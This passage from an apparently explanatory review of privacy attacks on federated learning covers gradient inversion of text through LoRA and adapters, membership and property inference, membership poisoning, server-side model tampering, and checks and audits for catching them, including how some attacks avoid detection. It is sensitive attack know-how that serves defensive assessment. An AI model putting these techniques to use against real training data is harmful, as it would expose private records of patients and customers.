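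| Film reviews in the batch | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| 2 | 72.0 | 93.6 |
| 4 | 58.4 | 89.3 |
| 8 | 39.2 | 73.5 |

Both attacks recovered a single long review almost completely, so length alone was not a serious obstacle. Recovery was harder when several long reviews were combined. SOMP scored 94.5 on batches of eight short sentences from a grammar dataset, and Li and Li report that it still recovers meaningful text from batches of 128 film reviews.

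Several local steps protect text much less than they protect images. On film-review snippets, SOMP scored 98.2 when clients running GPT-2 made two passes over their data and 93.9 when they made ten. The small learning rates used in fine-tuning probably explain this weak protection. If the model hardly changes during local training, the total change is close to a sum of gradients from the same model. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raised the score after ten passes to 99.1, which supports this explanation. A federation that fine-tunes a language model shouldn't rely on FedAvg to hide its text.

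### Recovering data from adapters

Training only adapters, which are small parts added to a large model, reduces the information in an update, but the protection this gives depends on the type of adapter and where it sits in the model.

The small matrices of low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limit attacks such as DAGER. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) explain in *MineGrad* that DAGER works on LoRA only if the total number of tokens in the batch does not exceed the rank of the matrices, and that ranks typically range from 1 to 64. A batch of eight 20-token messages contains 160 tokens, which would exceed even a rank of 64. MineGrad avoids this limit, but only by having the server alter the model.

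Ranks can be much higher. The question-answering experiment with a dishonest server used ranks of 512 and 1,024. If the token limit were the only constraint, a passive server could test for every token in two 512-token reviews at a rank of 1,024. Choosing a lower rank therefore helps protect text, although a better attack could weaken that protection.

A bottleneck adapter, a different kind of added part, compresses the values passing through the model, applies a simple function and expands them again. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) attacked models with this kind of adapter directly after the embedding layer. The embedding layer stays fixed, so the server knows the exact input each token would produce for the adapter. The server first works out which tokens the client used, then uses a second set of adapters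 deeper in the model to help arrange them into sentences.

With batches of up to 128 texts, this attack scored above 99 on both ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, and ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs. The texts came from collections of short sentences and review snippets, so the result is weak evidence about long documents. Chen and colleagues sometimes use "low-rank adapters" as a general term, but they state that the attack would not apply directly to ways of fine-tuning a small part of a model other than the one they attacked, so the result should not count as evidence that LoRA leaks whole batches of text.

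Guo and colleagues found that LoRA updates revealed low-resolution images but not high-resolution ones. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason such attacks fail. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, and the LoRA gradients combine information from all of them. An image with the right patches in the wrong order can produce nearly the same gradient as the original.

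Badiya and colleagues removed much of this ambiguity by having clients also train positional embeddings, which are numbers that encode each patch's position. They measured the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where a gain of 10 decibels means the average squared error is ten times smaller.

| Images and training | LoRA alone | LoRA with trainable positional embeddings |
|---|---|---|
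| CIFAR10, one image, one step | 15.8 | 25.9 |
| CIFAR10, batch of four, one step | 12.1 | 21.0 |
| Faces, 128 × 128 pixels, one step | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| CIFAR10, 16 images, several steps | 10.8–11.0 | 13.1–13.6 |

A score of 25.9 corresponds to a typical error of about 5% of the full brightness range, and a score of 13.6 to about 21%. FedAvg therefore removed most of the benefit for the attacker. At a rank of 16, the positional embeddings still improved the score by more than 10 decibels, so a low rank did not have the same effect. All these attacks used a generator trained on similar images, so their success also depends on what the attacker knows beforehand.

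Badiya and colleagues call their server honest-but-curious because it openly specifies the positional embeddings before training and then follows the protocol. But the server also benefits from the extra leakage. An assessor should therefore ask who chose the model's design and why it includes each trainable part, even if the server changes nothing secretly.

### Facts needed to judge the risk

The table lists what an assessor needs to find out about a system and how each answer affects the risk.

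| Question | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|
| Can the server read individual updates? | These attacks start from one client's update. Secure aggregation normally hides it. |
| What is the first layer that clients train? | A fully connected ReLU layer can allow exact recovery. A bottleneck adapter directly after the word embeddings can expose short texts. An initial convolution blocks direct division. |
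| What kind of data do clients hold? | An attacker can test text against a known vocabulary. Small images are easier to recover than large ones. |
| How few records can an update contain? | Fewer records usually mean more leakage. The minimum matters more than the average, because a client with three records sends an update based on only three. |
| How many local steps do clients take, and at what learning rate? | Several steps make images much harder to recover. They do little for text when the learning rate is small. |
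| Which values do clients send? | Low-rank LoRA matrices usually reveal less than a full update. Positional embeddings and normalisation averages can reveal more. |
| Do clients train in inference mode? | This can make a resistant image model vulnerable. |
| How far has training progressed? | Search works better on untrained models. The effect on division is unknown. |
| Which records are unusual? | Division tends to recover these first. |
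| What does the attacker already know? | Similar images or a suitable generator can make a search much stronger. |
| Do clients add noise to their updates? | Enough noise defeats these attacks, at some cost in accuracy. |

Suppose a bank trains a fully connected model on customer records and sends one gradient in each round. If each gradient covers 64 records, the result for motion sensors suggests that the server might recover all of them in the first round. With 256 records, it might recover about 30, probably those of the most unusual customers. More local steps could help protect the records, but Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi have not yet tested their attack on FedAvg, so the bank would have no measurement of how much.

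The code for that attack and for the search used by Valadi and colleagues is public, so an assessor can try both on the actual model. The test should include the first round, the smallest batch that any client might send and the most unusual records. If both attacks fail, the assessor has evidence that the model resists those two methods under the tested conditions only. The assessor should repeat the test whenever the model's design or the local training settings change.

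## Judging what can be inferred about membership and group properties

An attacker who cannot reconstruct any record may still be able to tell whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference), which client holds it (source inference) or what a client's records have in common (property inference). All three attacks can be passive, so an honest-but-curious server can attempt them.

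Membership inference does harm when being in the dataset is itself sensitive. If a model's training data came from a registry of cancer patients, anyone who confirms that a job applicant's record was in it learns that the applicant has had cancer. The attacker must already have a copy of the record or a good guess at its contents. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also describes a benign use, checking whether a platform has erased someone's data after a deletion request.

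### Why training records stand out

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss on the training records, so its loss is usually lower on those records than on similar records it was not trained on. The simplest attack classifies a record as a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is below a threshold.

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, attacked an image classifier that correctly classified 99% of its training images but only 44% of new ones. Using only the model's outputs, they correctly judged whether an image was in the training data 74.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A smaller gap between training and test accuracy doesn't guarantee privacy. Two other models had gaps of 16 and 18 percentage points, and an attack that used gradients judged membership correctly 64.3% and 74.3% of the time,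 respectively. The second model had 15 times as many parameters as the first.

Low loss can also mean that a record is easy. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, allows for this by training other models for comparison. It converts the probability p that a model gives to the correct label into a score:

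score = log(p / (1 − p))

Suppose models trained without record A give it an average score of 0 (a probability of 50% for the correct label), with a standard deviation of 1. The target model gives the correct label a probability of 95%, which is a score of 2.9. If the scores follow a normal distribution, only about 0.2% of models trained without record A would give it a score that high, so the record is probably a member. For record B, the target model's probability is 98%, a score of 3.9, but models trained without record B also give it an average score of 3.9. Record B has the lower loss, but its score is no evidence that it was in the training data. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best attack on a model's outputs when false alarms must be very rare.

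### What an attacker gains from many rounds

A user of the finished model has one version to study, while clients and the server receive many, and the server also has the individual updates. Each round gives more noisy evidence of whether the same record was used in training. If a member's score is typically half a standard deviation above a non-member's, one round is weak evidence of membership. Averaging over 25 independent rounds reduces the noise to a fifth, so the gap becomes 2.5 standard deviations. Real rounds aren't independent, so the actual gain is smaller.

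Nasr and colleagues tested federations with four participants. The table compares the accuracy of their passive attacks with that of an attack on the outputs of a finished model.

| Data and model | Server | Another client | User of a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, AlexNet | 85.1% | 73.1% | 74.2% |
| Small photographs, DenseNet | 79.2% | 72.2% | 67.7% |
| Hospital records | 66.4% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
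| Shopping histories | 72.4% | 65.8% | 67.6% |

The server did best in every row, but the client did better than the user in only one. The comparison is rough, because the finished models came from ordinary training on one dataset. Averaging also hides each participant's contribution from the others. In a separate test with AlexNet, a client's attack was 89.0% accurate with two participants and 67.2% with five. An attacker with a single phone among thousands would probably learn very little this way.

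The server's advantage came mostly from later rounds. Its attack on AlexNet was 57.4% accurate when it used five rounds from the first 25, and 85.1% accurate with five rounds between 100 and 300. Gradient inversion by search, however, works better on untrained models, so an assessor who tests only the first round could detect the risk of reconstruction but miss the risk of membership inference.

### Why average accuracy misleads

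Accuracy figures like these come from tests with equal numbers of members and non-members, but a real attacker may be looking for a few members among many non-members. Suppose an attacker has the records of 1,000 members and 99,000 non-members. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. Precision is the share of the records it calls members that do belong to members.

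| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Members found | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy on equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 800 | 19,800 | 4% | 80% |
| 50% | 1% | 500 | 990 | 34% | 74.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 100 | 990 | 9% | 54.5% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 100 | about 10 | 91% | 55% |

The attack with 80% accuracy is nearly useless for identifying members. The last two attacks find the same number of members and have almost the same accuracy, but cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% raises precision from 9% to 91%.

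Carlini and colleagues found this problem in practice. A simple loss attack was 60% accurate against an image classifier, but it found none of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, only 48% were members. The attack's accuracy came from recognising non-members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate.

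Another common measure, AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. It has the same weakness because it averages over all thresholds, including those with far too many false positives. *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on a model that classifies skin diseases. One attack had an AUC of 0.94 and found 22.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Another had a lower AUC, 0.87, but found 62.3% of members at the same false-positive rate.

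The choice of measure can also make a defence look better than it is. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence called HAMP on half the clients in a federation. One attack's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.62, but the share of members it found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rose from 6.4% to 13.6%. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, reports that defences based on knowledge distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, typically cut attack accuracy to about 50–55%. That figure alone doesn't show that everyone in the data is safe.

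Measuring a very low false-positive rate requires testing many non-members. At a rate of 0.01%, an assessor needs 10,000 of them to expect one false alarm, which may be why the federated experiments here use 0.1%.

### Recent attacks by a curious server

LiRA requires the attacker to train many comparison models, for which a server may lack suitable data. Zhu and colleagues' FedMIA attack uses the other clients' updates for comparison instead. In each round, the server calculates the gradient that the record being tested would produce and measures how similar in direction each client's update is to it. The server uses the other clients' similarity scores as a baseline for training without the record, and checks whether the target client's score is unusually high. It then averages the results over all rounds. The attack also discards other clients with extreme scores, since one of them may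 hold the record, but with ten clients no score can be extreme enough to trigger this rule.

Both teams tested FedMIA with ten clients, the ResNet18 model and CIFAR-100 images. The table gives the share of members FedMIA found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The parameter β controls how the labels are divided among clients, and a smaller β makes their data differ more.

| Division of labels | Zhu and colleagues, 300 rounds | Bai and colleagues, 100 rounds |
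|---|---|---|
| Even | 68.7% | 12.6% |
| β = 10 | 70.7% | 26.5% |
| β = 1 | 81.0% | 58.6% |
| β = 0.5 | Not tested | 76.0% |
| β = 0.1 | 98.9% | Not tested |

With 1,000 members and 99,000 non-members, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly identify 99 people as members. The two results for evenly divided data would then give precisions of 87% and 56%, so even the weaker attack could expose some people with fair confidence.

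The number of rounds probably explains part of the gap, since Zhu and colleagues found that the attack improved rapidly until about round 200. The two teams may also have trained their models differently. An assessor should therefore test an attack over the number of rounds the federation will run, rather than rely on either figure.

The results for skewed data also need careful interpretation. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a client holds only one class of image, the label alone is a strong clue to membership. Some of the 98.9% may therefore come from recognising the client's usual kind of data rather than from memorisation of the particular record. Comparing the attack with a guess based only on labels would show how much the updates add.

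Zhu and colleagues also found that FedMIA generally worked better as they added clients, perhaps because the server had more updates to compare. Adding participants can therefore help a curious server, even though it can protect against a curious client. FedMIA did much worse on image generators, where it found at most 4.5% of members. Zhu and colleagues note that secure aggregation blocks the attack.

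Bai and colleagues propose a defence in which trusted clients cooperate. Each client trains on only some classes in a round, so it uses each record less often, and the clients add noise that cancels when the server combines their updates. With labels divided at β = 0.5, protecting two clients reduced the share of members that FedMIA found from 76.0% to 0.2%. The protection looked weaker when the attacker knew which clients were cooperating and attacked their combined model. Against this attack on CIFAR-100, the defence lowered the AUC from 0.68 to 0.56, but the share of members found rose from 1.5% to 5.5%. The paper nevertheless describes the defence as robust to such attackers, which is hard to reconcile with that increase.

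### Which client holds a record

In source inference, the attacker already knows that a record is in the federation and tries to learn which participant it came from. Suppose a psychiatric hospital, a children's hospital and a general hospital train a model together. Learning that an adult's record came from the psychiatric hospital would reveal more about that person than knowing only that the record is in the federation.

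*Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes an attack by an honest-but-curious server under FedAvg. The server computes the record's loss on each client's locally trained model and attributes the record to the client with the lowest loss. If the three hospitals' models have losses of 0.40, 0.05 and 0.35, it picks the second. *Source Inference Attacks* (2023) shows that this is no better than guessing when the losses are all the same, but that differences in how the local models fit their own data give the attacker an advantage. Hospitals with distinctive patients are therefore easier to identify. FedMIA can also be used for this, since it tests whether a particular client trained on the record.

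One person's records may also be spread across several organisations. *Res-MIA* (2026) cites earlier work in which an attacker combined signals from many rounds to infer whether a federation of institutions held any data about a given person, even under certain privacy defences.

### What a client's records have in common

Property inference can reveal facts unrelated to the model's purpose. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with an attacker that takes part as a client. The attacker subtracts its own update from the change in the shared model, which leaves the other clients' combined update. It calculates gradients on its own examples, some with the property and some without, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. It then applies the classifier to the other clients' combined update.

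In a two-party test, the shared model learned to recognise gender from photographs, and the attacker inferred with an AUC of 1.0 whether the people in a batch wore sunglasses, although sunglasses had almost no correlation with gender in the data. The model's early layers had learned to separate many visual features, including some irrelevant to its task. In other tests, the attacker identified doctors' specialties from updates based on patients' reviews, and detected when photographs of a particular person entered and left the training data. Someone who could monitor a client in this way might learn when its owner started seeing a psychiatrist.

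These conditions favoured the attacker. With only two parties, the attacker saw the other party's gradient for a single batch, and in the sunglasses test either all the photographs in a batch had the property or none did. The attack performed worse on image tasks with more than about a dozen participants, although it could still identify many review writers with 30 participants. FedAvg greatly reduced the information available, but Melis and colleagues could still infer that a particular person's photographs were in the data.

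A server can easily learn the mix of labels in a client's batch. In a standard classifier trained with FedSGD, the gradient for each class's output bias equals the average probability the model gives that class minus the class's share of the batch. Suppose an untrained model gives each of four diagnoses a probability of 25%, and the gradient for depression is −0.35. Depression then makes up 0.25 + 0.35, or 60%, of the batch. If the client is a company's health service, an insurer with this figure could raise the price of cover for all the staff.

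This calculation becomes less accurate when clients take several local training steps. *Fed-Listing* (2026) describes an attack designed for this case, aimed at models that process networks of linked records. The server simulates federations with known mixes of labels, then trains an attack model to estimate a client's mix from its last-layer gradients over many rounds.

Researchers disagree about how serious property inference is. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that it is generally a minor privacy risk because it concerns a whole dataset, not a particular person. But the paper makes an exception for federated learning when a client's data, such as health measurements on a phone, describe only one or a few people. For a hospital, the same attack may reveal something about the institution or a group without exposing any individual patient.

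Defences against membership inference may not prevent attackers from inferring group properties. Melis and colleagues point out that differential privacy for single records limits membership inference but not the inference of a property that many records share. Raj and colleagues list an attack that infers properties from the shared model even under secure aggregation.

### Clues in encrypted traffic

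An eavesdropper can learn about a federation without reading any update or model, because encryption hides the contents of messages but not their size, direction or timing. *FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) used these patterns to infer what kind of neural network a device was training.

In one study, an eavesdropper at a Wi-Fi access point recorded traffic from a small embedded computer, a Windows laptop and a MacBook. The devices trained either convolutional networks on images or recurrent networks on sequences, such as heart traces and motion-sensor readings. Convolutional networks produced sparse bursts of traffic, while traffic from recurrent networks was more regular. From about five minutes of traffic, a classifier identified the network type with an F1 score of at least 0.98 for both types when its training data covered all the models. When the test included models absent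 from the training data, the scores were about 0.91 for convolutional networks and 0.88 for recurrent ones.

The harm is modest compared with membership inference. An attacker who learns the network type can guess whether a device holds images or sequences, but learns nothing about a particular record, and every participant in the federation already knows the network type. The test covered only three client devices, each training one model at a time, with the feature that disguises a device's network address switched off. Because the two network types were trained on different kinds of data, the classifier may have relied partly on differences between the datasets.

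The same information can help an attacker damage training. When Shuvo and colleagues correctly identified a convolutional network and then cut one client's connection speed by two-thirds, the shared model took 109% longer to reach 90% accuracy. Padding messages to a standard size and varying when clients send them would hide some of the pattern, but both use extra bandwidth or time, which phones are least able to spare.

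## Poisoning that leaks data, and leaked data that strengthens poisoning

The inference attacks described so far can work without any change to training. An attacker who interferes with training can learn more by making the model respond differently to records inside and outside the training data. In their survey of membership inference, Bai and colleagues note that insiders in a federation can do this by manipulating the model. Leaks can also strengthen poisoning, because leaked updates and data help a poisoner imitate honest clients.

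### Raising the error on a record

Suppose a malicious client wants to know whether any honest client holds a certain record. It sends updates that raise the model's error on that record, then checks the error again in the next version of the shared model. If an honest client holds the record, its ordinary training pulls the error back down; otherwise, the error stays high.

For example, suppose the model's loss is 0.30 on both record A, which an honest client holds, and record B, which nobody holds. A passive attacker who looks only at the loss can't tell them apart. In each round, the active attacker adds 0.50 to both losses, and the honest client's training then removes half of record A's excess over 0.30. After three rounds, the loss is 0.74 on record A and 1.80 on record B. With cross-entropy loss, this means the model's probability for the correct label has fallen from 74% to 48% for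 record A and to 17% for record B.

Nasr and colleagues used gradient ascent for this purpose, changing the model in the direction that raises the loss on the target records. An update built this way may point in an unusual direction, so a robust aggregation rule might discard it. AGREvader, a 2023 attack, gives the target records false labels and mixes the resulting gradients with gradients from correctly labelled records. This keeps the malicious update close to the honest ones.

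*Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further in an attack called FedPoisonMIA. The attacker points the malicious update as far away from the honest ones as possible, but never by more than the widest angle between two honest updates. If that angle is 70 degrees, the malicious update stays within 70 degrees of every honest one. A rule that looks for outliers may then discard an honest update, the scapegoat of the title, instead of the malicious one.

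Their main tests had ten clients, one of them malicious, and eight took part in each round. The attacker could see the honest updates and tried to classify 300 records as members or non-members. The table gives the attacker's accuracy under plain averaging with evenly divided data, where guessing would score 50%. The last column compares the shared model's accuracy with its accuracy when the attacker was passive.

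| Data | Passive attack | Gradient ascent | AGREvader | FedPoisonMIA | Model accuracy lost under FedPoisonMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas100, hospital records | 64.3% | 82.6% | 80.4% | 89.7% | 0.4 points |
| CIFAR10, small photographs | 58.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% | 91.3% | 1.5 points |
| STL10, photographs | 61.7% | 80.7% | 79.7% | 90.0% | 2.9 points |
| FER2013, facial expressions | 63.0% | 82.3% | 88.3% | 93.3% | 1.7 points |

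An operator would probably not notice losses this small. The largest losses in the paper's synchronous tests were about 7 points. In a few tests the model did better with the attack than without it, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The attack accuracies somewhat overstate what a real attacker could achieve, because each comes from the attack's best round, and an attacker who doesn't know which records are members can't tell which round that was. The published precision and recall imply that FedPoisonMIA misclassified between 8% and 21% of non-members as members in these four tests. In the earlier example of 1,000 members among 100,000 candidates, only about 5% to 11% of the records it identified as members would be members. The attack is more dangerous to someone the attacker already has good reason to suspect is in the data.

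### Robust rules against membership poisoning

The next table shows FedPoisonMIA's accuracy under different aggregation rules, again with evenly divided data. The angular trimmed mean is a defence that Mo and colleagues propose. The server calculates each update's average angle to all the others, discards the updates with the largest averages and takes the mean of the rest.

| Data | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | Average with noise added by the server | Angular trimmed mean |
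|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas100 | 89.7% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 89.0% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR10 | 91.3% | 75.3% | 85.7% | 91.3% | 71.3% |
| STL10 | 90.0% | 86.3% | 83.3% | 92.0% | 82.7% |
| FER2013 | 93.3% | 81.6% | 93.6% | 92.0% | 78.6% |

The median and the trimmed mean gave uneven protection, and on the hospital records the median gave none. The noise made almost no difference, although more noise might have. The angular trimmed mean did best on all four datasets, but the attack still did far better than guessing. On CIFAR10 and FER2013, the ordinary median was within four points of the angular trimmed mean.

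Two other results weaken the case for the new defence. In a separate comparison on the hospital records, the attack's accuracy was 88.0% with the defence and 88.4% with plain averaging, which would mean the defence gives almost no protection. This comparison may have used different settings from the earlier one. Mo and colleagues also tested an attacker that knows about the defence and adapts to it, but it reached only 74.3% on the hospital records, compared with 80.3% for the ordinary version. A well-informed attacker could use the ordinary version instead, so the test is no evidence that the defence withstands a good adaptive attack.

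One malicious client in ten is a large share. With only one malicious client, the attack became less accurate as the total number of clients grew to 30. When three clients in ten were malicious, it was almost 100% accurate under plain averaging and the trimmed mean. The attack is therefore mainly a concern for federations of institutions.

### When the server alters the model

A malicious server can also expose data by sending clients a model that makes their updates more revealing. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main methods. In a 2022 attack by Fowl and colleagues, the server inserts extra layers near the model's input. Each neuron in the first of these layers responds only to records above a certain threshold on some measure, such as brightness.

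Suppose three images have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the first two neurons have thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4. The first neuron responds to all three images and the second only to the brighter two. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves only the darkest image's contribution. Dividing the weight gradient in that difference by the bias gradient recovers the image.

A large batch gives little protection if the layer has enough neurons. With 1,000 thresholds that divide the data evenly, an image in a batch of 64 has a 94% chance of being alone in its interval. If secure aggregation adds together the updates from ten such batches, the chance is still 53%. The server could recover about half the images from the sum, though it might not know which client each one came from.

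LOKI, a 2024 attack, gives each client a different version of the inserted layers, so that each client's gradients remain distinguishable in the sum. In a 2022 attack by Wen and colleagues, the server sets most of the weights in the model's final layer to zero instead of adding layers, which makes one record dominate the gradient of a whole batch.

Clients can detect much of this tampering if they look for it. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argue that these attacks can't be both highly effective and hard to detect. Inserted layers are the easiest to catch, because when the client's copy of the model lacks a layer, common model-loading software either reports an error or ignores that layer. Altered parameters can also be conspicuous, for instance when the first filters pass an image through almost unchanged.

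But no single check is enough. One earlier check looks for a record that dominates a batch's gradient. Wang and Li found that it missed the attack by Fowl and colleagues, which isolates many records at once instead of magnifying one. SEER, an attack from 2024, is even harder to detect because the server trains the altered model together with a secret decoder, so the changes look like ordinary learning. SEER can extract an image with a chosen property from a batch of 512. According to Wang and Li, though, it relies on batch normalisation and on clients that take only one training step, and practical federations often avoid both.

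Carletti and colleagues tested client-side checks against SEER and three other attacks that leave the model's design unchanged. The checks look for neurons with nearly identical weights and for suspiciously regular biases. They also compare the new model with the last one the client trained and raise an alarm if the loss on the client's own data jumps or the gradients shrink sharply. In simulations with 10 and 100 clients, the checks detected every tampered model in all 22 configurations.

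False alarms varied much more. In the worst configuration, the checks flagged 33.9% of honest rounds, or about 68 false alarms for a client that joins 200 rounds. More conservative thresholds reduced this to 4.1%, or about eight false alarms, while detection stayed close to 100%. Clients that took part only occasionally could also use the checks, even though their last model was out of date.

These results are encouraging, but the four attacks predate the checks, and a server that knew about the checks could try to train a model that passes them. The checks also take time. Measuring the loss took 1.4 seconds for one model and 3.1 seconds for a larger one on a data-centre graphics processor, and would take much longer on a phone.

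Other published attacks depend on clients applying whatever the server sends without checking it. In one, by Diana and colleagues, the server changes the model's parameters but not its design. Carletti and colleagues didn't test that attack, so it is unknown whether their checks would catch it.

### What a poisoner gains from honest updates

To make poisoned updates resemble honest ones, an attacker needs to know what the honest ones look like. *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on Krum by someone who can see every honest update. The attacker submits the average of the honest updates with a large change to one parameter.

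Suppose a model has a million parameters, and two honest updates typically differ by 0.01 in each. The two updates are then 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 apart, and each is about 7.1 from the honest average. An attacker that starts from the average can change one parameter by 7.1, about 700 times the usual difference. Its update is still about as far from each honest update as the honest updates are from each other, because 7.1² + 7.1² is about 10².

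An attacker that can't see honest updates has to estimate their average. Chang and colleagues assume that a poisoner has data similar to other clients' and can therefore train on it to produce honest-looking updates. If all clients' data are similar, how much the attacker can alter its update without being detected depends on how many of these honest-looking updates it can average.

| What the attacker can average | Largest hidden change to one parameter |
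|---|---|
| 1 update of its own | 0 |
| 2 updates of its own | 5.0 |
| 5 updates of its own | 6.3 |
| 10 updates of its own | 6.7 |
| All the honest updates, if there are many | 7.1 |

Access to honest updates therefore helps an attacker with one client a great deal, but adds little for an attacker with ten. It helps more when clients' data differ, because the attacker's own records are then a poor guide to what others will send. An attacker who has reconstructed records from other clients' updates could also train on them to imitate those clients more convincingly.

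The benefit to attackers of seeing honest updates varies across experiments. In tests by Fang and colleagues, access to every update made attacks on the trimmed mean more damaging on digits but not on tissue images. In tests by Mo and colleagues on evenly divided hospital records with plain averaging, membership poisoning was 89.7% accurate with access to honest updates and 84.3% accurate without it. They report that accuracy fell by at most 8.0% without access, but their tables show a larger drop, from 93.0% to 83.8%, for the median with uneven data.

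That comparison isn't a clean test, because the attacker with access to honest updates controlled one client in ten, while the attacker without it controlled ten in 50. Having twice the share of clients probably made up for some of what the second attacker couldn't see, so the figures may understate how much access to honest updates helps an attacker.

Chen and colleagues, who compared backdoor attacks under more practical conditions than most studies use, object that such access is unrealistic. A malicious client would have to wait for the slowest honest client before designing its own update, and might then miss the deadline for sending it. They therefore let malicious clients see only one another's updates. They support this objection only by argument, since their published results don't compare attackers with and without access.

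The objection is convincing when the attacker is a phone in a large federation, but weaker for other attackers. An intruder at the server can see every update and pass what it learns to a malicious client for use in the next round. A client can also get part of this information without an accomplice. If five banks all join every round, a dishonest one can subtract its own update from the total, as in property inference, and learn the other four's average one round late. It still doesn't know how widely the four differ, which determines how far it can shift its own update without standing out.

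A defender should therefore restrict access to individual updates but not rely on their secrecy. The divide-and-conquer defence of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, for example, lost its clear advantage on uneven data once attackers could see honest updates.

### What monitoring can miss

Stable accuracy does not show that a model is free of poisoning. Membership poisoning reduced the shared model's accuracy on hospital records by less than half a percentage point. A malicious server can also tamper with only the victims' copies while the other clients train the genuine model, as in the simulations by Carletti and colleagues. The altered model's accuracy collapsed on a victim's own data, however, so the victim could see a problem that tests of the shared model might miss.

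Chen and colleagues advise operators to monitor overall accuracy and watch for unstable results and unexplained losses. These checks could expose clumsy poisoning, but probably not an attack that barely affects accuracy. Operators also need evidence about what clients do with the model.

*Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026) proposes an audit for federations of institutions with a trusted server. In each round, the server sends clients 16 unpredictable examples and asks for a fingerprint of the gradient they produce. A client that has altered its copy of the model returns the wrong fingerprint. The server accepts small mismatches because honest clients with different processors and software get slightly different results. In tests on ordinary processors, these differences affected at most 3.2% of the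 fingerprint, below the 5% limit. Results from graphics processors differed much more, so clients must run the audit on ordinary processors.

With five clients and CIFAR10 images, the audit caught attackers in all 48 cases, with mismatches of at least 65%, and the fingerprints raised no false alarms. Some attackers used gradient ascent, and the rest used the shared model to help generate examples resembling other clients' data. But when the same attackers answered the audit from an untouched copy of the model and attacked with a second copy, it caught them in none of 48 cases.

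The audit also misses attackers that alter only the update they send, as in AGREvader. It would probably miss FedPoisonMIA for the same reason. The only clue to a passive attacker is a slow response, and Kuehne-Schlinkert found that clue unreliable. One version of the timing test wrongly flagged half the honest clients when simulated network delays varied by 200 milliseconds, and another never detected the attacker.

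The audit misclassified 15 of the 16 detected attackers that were generating examples that looked like private data, labelling them as clients trying to corrupt the model. An operator who finds a manipulated model or update therefore shouldn't assume that the attacker aimed to damage accuracy. The operator should also investigate whose data the attacker might have been trying to expose, and for how many rounds.

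Honest clients may notice membership poisoning more easily than the server, because they hold the records whose loss the attacker raises. The loss check by Carletti and colleagues could be a starting point, although they tested it only against malicious servers and it might miss an attack on a few records. Clients would need to run such a check themselves, since Kuehne-Schlinkert's audit assumes that the server is trustworthy.

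## Checking updates that secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the clients' updates without revealing any individual update. In the most common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number called a mask. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the masked updates.

Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 3, 5 and 7. Each pair shares a mask, which is 4 for A and B, −2 for A and C, and 6 for B and C.

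| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | + 4 + (−2) | 5 |
| B | 5 | − 4 + 6 | 7 |
| C | 7 | − (−2) − 6 | 3 |
| Sum | 15 | 0 | 15 |

These masks are small to keep the arithmetic simple. In a real system, clients draw masks from a very large range, and any total outside the range wraps round like the hours on a clock. Every possible message is then equally likely whatever the update, so nobody can learn anything about the update from one message alone.

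Each parameter needs its own mask, so each pair of clients agrees on a short seed and computes the masks from it. *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) explains that the seeds typically come from a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a connection that others can read. The masks therefore depend on public-key cryptography. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) describes masks whose secrecy doesn't depend on a hard mathematical problem, but every client must send an encoded key to every other client, which means 9,900 keys for 100 clients.

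When a client drops out, the masks it shares with other clients no longer cancel. If C drops out before sending its message, the server has 5 + 7 = 12, although A's and B's updates add up to 8. The extra 4 comes from the masks they share with C. Clients therefore give one another pieces of their seeds in advance, so that the remaining clients can help the server rebuild C's masks and subtract them.

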